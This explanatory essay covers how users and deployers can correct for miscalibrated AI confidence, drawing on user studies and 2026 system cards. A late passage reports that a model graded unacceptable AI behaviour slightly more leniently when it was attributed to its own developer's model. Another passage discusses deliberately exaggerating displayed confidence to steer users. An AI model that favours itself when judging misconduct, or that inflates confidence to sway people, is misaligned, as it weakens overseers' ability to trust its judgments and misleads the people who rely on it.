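Some participants may have applied the example as a rule. The AI's average stated confidence was 80%, and it was right 70% of the time. Subtracting 20 points would have given 60%, and the equivalent shift in log-odds would have given 51%. People without AI help were right about 65% of the time on these photos, so either figure would have made the AI look less accurate than a person working alone. Some of the extra underreliance may therefore have come from a misleading example. But the example can't explain the results for the underconfident AI,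 because people who followed that one literally would have relied on the AI too much.

Some evidence suggests that an accurate number would work better. When Lu and Yin told people how accurate a model had been, people followed it more if it had been more accurate. That figure described the model's accuracy directly, so nobody had to convert one percentage into another.

#### People who already discount

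A published factor can also make an experienced user's estimates worse, because it repeats a correction they already make. Suppose an overseer has correctly learned to read an AI's 90% as 70%, and the deployer then publishes the same shift of −1.35 in log-odds. If the overseer applies that shift to their already corrected 70%, they get about 38%, just as they would if the deployer had recalibrated the display without telling them.

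The overseer's estimate was exactly right before and is now 32 points too low. Someone who had never heard of the bias would give an estimate only 20 points too high.

| User's existing habit | Reads 90% as | Reads 90% as, after adding the published shift |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90% | 70% |
| Half the right correction | 82% | 54% |
| The full correction | 70% | 38% |

In this example, the factor helps newcomers most. It harms anyone who has already made more than about two-fifths of the correction, and the harm is greatest for people who have learned the most from experience.

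The deployer can avoid much of this by publishing the corrected figure instead of the size of the correction. "When this version states 90%, it is right 70% of the time" gives users a figure to use in place of their own estimate. Some people will still subtract a few points because they distrust the AI in general, but they have no second calculation to do.

### Is publishing better than correcting the output?

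Li and colleagues regard well-calibrated confidence as the fundamental solution, and their experiments support this view. People gained 11.9 and 12.5 points in accuracy from the well-calibrated AI, and no more than 8.0 from a miscalibrated one, with or without help.

Recalibration also saves users from learning a new rule after each model update, because a displayed 70% keeps the same meaning if the deployer refits its correction for every version. Software can also apply a different correction to each of 30 types of task, which few people could remember. The deployer still has to grade as many answers as it would for a published table. When it first corrects the display, it should tell existing users, so that they stop discounting the displayed confidence themselves.

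This approach works much less well for free text, because a deployer can shift a percentage in log-odds but not a phrase like "I'm fairly sure". Michael and colleagues had no rule for scoring model responses such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", so they dropped 54 of them. Also, in a long answer, "probably" may apply to only one claim out of ten.

A deployer could add a separate, calibrated percentage to each answer, but readers would still see the confident prose beside it. The deployer could also rewrite the prose to match a measured probability, which helped readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment with older models. Otherwise, the most useful figure for free text may simply be how often the system answers that type of question correctly.

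#### Deliberately adjusted confidence

Well-calibrated figures may not produce the best decisions if people give them too little weight. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested whether exaggerated confidence would help on four tasks with two possible answers each: identifying the period of a painting, identifying a city, detecting sarcasm and guessing someone's income level. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants.

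People changed their answers after seeing roughly half of the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict these reactions, then searched for the distortion of confidence that would most improve people's final answers. The distortion had this form:

log-odds of displayed confidence = β + α × log-odds of actual confidence

This is a discount rule in reverse, applied before the user sees the figure. For example, with β = 1 and α = 1, the display turns 50% into 73%, 60% into 80% and 90% into 96%.

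Exaggerating the confidence improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks among new American participants. Among 100 British participants, who did only the painting and city tasks, it raised final accuracy by 5.2 points on average. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from both countries (p = 0.009).

The method worked because the advice was more accurate than the people who received it. The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time in these tests, while earlier participants were right 64% to 73% of the time before seeing any advice. In simulations, the benefit fell from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate. If users knew more than the AI, making it look more confident would probably harm their decisions.

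The benefit might not last, either. Participants received no feedback on individual questions, and the method assumes that people's reactions stay the same. In Li and Steyvers's study, participants saw every outcome and learned to correct for an overconfident AI within 50 trials. If users did the same, they would cancel the exaggeration, and the deployer would have to exaggerate more to get the same effect.

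Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use yet. Li and colleagues warn that a deployer with a stake in the decision could use it to steer people towards choices that harm them. A deployer that exaggerated its displayed confidence would also make any published calibration figures useless to people who see only the display.

#### Change notices

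A change notice explains to users how a new version behaves differently. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* is a detailed example for developers. It organises its advice by the behaviour a developer might observe, such as an agent stopping before its work is done. Its listed topics include approvals, progress updates, final reports and refusals, but not how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

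A deployer could help overseers with a short entry such as "Answers stated at 90% were right 70% of the time in the last version and are right 82% of the time in this one." This requires good data. If each version's accuracy is measured to within 3 points, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 4.2 points, so the deployer can't reliably report a smaller change.

Ferrario and Hatherley also favour what Hatherley calls dynamic model reporting, in which the provider updates its documentation throughout a system's life instead of writing it once at release. For discount rules, the provider would update one calibration table that users already know how to find. It could then send notices only about changes large enough to matter.

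#### Questions with known answers

Overseers can also test their own rule on questions with known answers. After an update, an overseer might give the AI 40 such questions and write down how likely they think each reply is to be right before looking at the correct answer. They would then compare the sum of these probabilities with the number of replies that were right.

Suppose the AI states 90% on all 40 questions and the overseer reads every 90% as 70%, and so expects 28 right answers. By the two-standard-error test used in earlier sections, 34 or more right answers suggest that the rule lowers the AI's stated confidence too much, and 22 or fewer suggest that it lowers it too little. If the update has raised the AI's true accuracy at that level to 90%, the test will detect the change about 90% of the time. With only 20 questions, it would do so about 39% of the time. Smaller changes are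 harder to detect. Even with 40 questions, the test would miss a rise from 70% to 80% about seven times in ten.

This method has an advantage over any published figure because the overseer tests the version, settings and type of task they use. It shows them the outcomes of answers they would normally reject. It also avoids correcting twice, because it tests the overseer's whole rule, however they arrived at it.

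The questions should come from the organisation's own closed cases. Michael and colleagues note that models have probably seen the answers to some public question sets during training, so a model may do better on those than on new work. The organisation has to replace its questions from time to time. One colleague could run the test for a whole team.

A very short test may not improve decisions, because an overseer who reacts strongly to ten answers may replace a good rule with a worse one.

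### What a usable factor would state

A correction factor is useful only if overseers can tell whether it applies to the answer in front of them. The entries below are for an invented legal assistant.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and product | Version 4.2 in the web app, with default settings |
| Tasks | Questions about English employment law, drawn at random from users' requests |
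| Elicitation method | The user asks for a percentage from 0 to 100 in the same conversation, after the answer |
| Result | Of 900 answers stated at 90%, 630 were right |
| Uncertainty | 70%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 73% |
| How to use it | Use 70% in place of your own estimate, and don't subtract anything further |
| Expiry | The next change to the model, system prompt or routing, or three months at most |

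The interval accounts only for random variation in the choice of the 900 questions. It doesn't cover other kinds of questions, so a user who asks about Scottish property law can't rely on it.

The deployer should describe how it elicited the model's confidence in as much detail as it describes the model version, because models tend to be more confident in answers that appear as their own. It should also state whether it has already corrected the displayed figure. Otherwise, a careful user might use the published table to correct it again.

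An expiry date matters because versions change often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) dates from 9 July, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from 3 September and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) from 17 November. A correction factor for GPT-5.6 would have been current for eight weeks, and one for GPT-6 Astra for less than eleven. If the deployer had taken three weeks after release to grade the answers, users would have had the GPT-5.6 factor for only five weeks before the next version.

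The deployer also needs a way to correct mistakes in the factors it publishes. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after publication because it had run them with the wrong configuration. Anthropic corrected several details in the Fable 5 card after two days. Readers of a system card may never need the corrected number, but overseers need to be told if a factor they have been using is wrong.

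### What developers' system cards report

Calibration figures would fit naturally in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. The 2026 cards from OpenAI and Anthropic report useful facts about errors, but their main tests of factual accuracy don't compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors. It reports how often the model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors and that the rates don't represent normal use. Anyone who used these rates to discount the model's answers would trust it far too little. OpenAI lists only this test under "Hallucinations" in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from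 7 October, and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

Comparing one card with the next doesn't reliably show how a model's bias has changed, either. OpenAI says its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models. It also says readers generally shouldn't compare safety scores across cards, because its tests and grading methods change.

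Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 comes closer to what overseers need. The company tested Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, on factual questions from 41 topics without web search. It sorted the replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.57.

A net score doesn't show how much to trust an answer the model gives. The two invented models below have the same net score.

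| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.50 | 78% |
| Model B | 52% | 2% | 46% | 0.50 | 96% |

The difference arises in practice too. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the index that uses this test, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI. But it ranked only 15th on a measure of how well models admit ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer.

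Anthropic also charts the three shares separately, so readers can work out how often the model is right when it answers. That figure could serve as a rough correction for a system that states no confidence, but it applies only to factual questions without web search. According to the card, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers. Users who had learned to trust Mythos 5 whenever it answered would have reason to check whether they can do the same with Mythos 5.1.

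The same card reports another bias that could matter to overseers. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade records of unacceptable AI behaviour, it gave slightly higher scores if the prompt attributed the behaviour to Claude instead of another company's model. The difference was about 0.1 points out of 10, too small to need correcting, but the report shows that a developer can measure and publish a specific bias in a particular model version.

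Measuring calibration would take only a small addition to the factual test. Anthropic already grades every answer, so it could also ask the model for its percentage confidence in each one and publish the share of correct answers at each confidence level. OpenAI could do the same with a random sample of questions rather than the flagged conversations, which would exaggerate the bias.
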